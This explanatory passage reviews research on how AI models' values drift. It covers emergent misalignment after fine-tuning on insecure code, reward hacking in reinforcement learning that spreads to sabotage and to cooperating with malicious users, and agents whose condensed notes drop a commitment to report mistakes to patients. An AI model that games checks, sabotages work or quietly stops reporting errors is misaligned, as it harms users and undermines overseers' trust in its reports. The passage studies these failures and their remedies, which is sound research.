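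If the theory is right, harmless training could erode a model's values without teaching it anything bad, simply by weakening shallow, later learning. Similarly, a person under stress may fall back into an accent they had trained themselves out of. The pretrained behavior would be more stable than the values developers chose to teach the model afterward.

### When a narrow lesson changes broad values

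In the experiments above, the new task had nothing to do with values. A different problem arises when the task itself involves bad conduct in one narrow area. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The trained model then gave alarming answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

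A control experiment trained a model on equally insecure code, but the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't have been responsible. The difference seems to lie in what the answers imply about the assistant, since giving someone flawed code without telling them is deceptive, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

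The two-weight network can show how training on one kind of request changes behavior on others. Let x1 be 1 in every situation, x2 be 1 only when the request is about programming, and the output be how far the network acts in the user's interest. With both weights at 0.5, the output is 1 for programming requests, where the inputs are (1, 1), and 0.5 for other requests, where they are (1, 0). If training now sets the target for programming to 0, it lowers both weights equally, to 0. The output for other requests also falls from 0.5 to 0, though every training example was about programming. If training had also included other requests with their original target of 0.5, the weights would have ended at (0.5, −0.5), and only the output for programming would have changed.

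Interference through shared connections contributes here too, but forgetting doesn't fully explain the result. The model trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests, unlike a model trained to stop refusing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same spread of misalignment in models that had no safety training to forget. They identified patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to a kind of character, and strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how misaligned the model was.

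The same researchers restored a misaligned model's good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples. This resembles the quick relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw in networks that seemed to have forgotten everything. The model's earlier disposition may have remained largely intact but unused.

Emergent misalignment can also come from reinforcement learning, although that method caused little drift in the tests by Elcock and colleagues. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by satisfying the automatic check without solving the problem. The model also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage work. Elcock and colleagues cite this study as one reason not to treat reinforcement learning as safe in itself. They based their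 own rewards on mathematics answers and unit tests, and left the effect of weaker checks to later work.

Ordinary safety training then repaired the cheating model's behavior in conversations, but not in tasks where it acted on its own. Its values now depended on context, like those of the two-weight network at (0.5, −0.5). One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the misconduct no longer spread to other behavior. As with the security class, training on the same act had a different effect when the act was permitted.

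Most studies of drift after harmless training used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than leading commercial models. Elcock and colleagues acknowledge that testing larger models would require industrial resources. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a commercial model, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Size alone is therefore unlikely to prevent emergent misalignment, although it could still affect how strongly a given lesson spreads.

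### Drift while the weights stay frozen

A model's behavior can also change through its notes and instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a method that repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions without changing its weights. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% while the method was working on them, then fell almost all the way back after it moved on to biology. Another method, which kept a running playbook of advice, showed a similar rise and fall. A model can evidently forget abruptly without any change to its weights if new advice displaces the old.

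Values could drift in the same way. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses the title term for a gradual decline in the behavior of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often together. One example is a financial assistant whose reports slowly shift from describing risks to describing opportunities, though nobody told it to change its tone. Rath's evidence comes from simulations whose rules he chose, so it shows what this drift might look like but not how often it happens in real agents.

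Rewriting notes could make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant keeps a page of advice and condenses it every week. The page first reads, "Tell patients about every mistake, and keep reports short." After a month it reads, "Keep reports short, and include mistakes that matter." Later it reads only, "Keep reports short." Each version is a fair summary of the last, but the commitment to tell patients about every mistake is gone. Templates in adaptive resonance theory can erode in the same way at low vigilance.

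This kind of drift is easier to reverse than a change in the weights. Deleting the notes restores the original model exactly, as removing an adapter does. Anyone can also read the notes to see what has changed, though a long record may contain hundreds of small pieces of advice that look harmless one at a time. Rath proposes resetting drifting agents by clearing their accumulated context, but this also removes useful knowledge. He also proposes showing them examples of their own early behavior, which is a form of replay.

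Like any written standard, the notes also depend on the model that interprets them. In the tests by Elcock and colleagues, supervised training made one model markedly worse at following explicit instructions.

### When the right answer changes

Measuring drift from the original model assumes that the original was right. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that the target of alignment shifts as laws, policies and cultural norms change and developers discover new failures. Behdin and colleagues also list updated safety rules as one reason a deployed system should keep learning.

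Alignment forgetting and alignment conflict are different problems that look alike in a test score. In forgetting, a model stops following a rule that still applies, while in conflict, two rules that both apply require different behavior. According to *Beyond Static Models*, most current methods deal only with forgetting. Replay has this limit too, since replaying old examples that contradict a new rule only produces a compromise between the old rule and the new one.

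Some of the methods in the survey give older preferences an explicit weight during training, so developers can decide how far new ones should override them. Developers still have to decide which rules take priority when they conflict, and whether a rule should apply everywhere or only in some countries or professions. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest freezing the parts of a model that hold its safety rules and putting changeable preferences in adapters. However, freezing weights doesn't prevent an adapter from overriding the rules they hold.

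Tests for drift have to change when the rules change. Suppose a hospital used to have its assistant report only staff mistakes, and now wants it to report software errors too. A test based on the old rule would count every report of a software error as drift, and a penalty for departing from the original model would discourage the assistant from reporting these errors.
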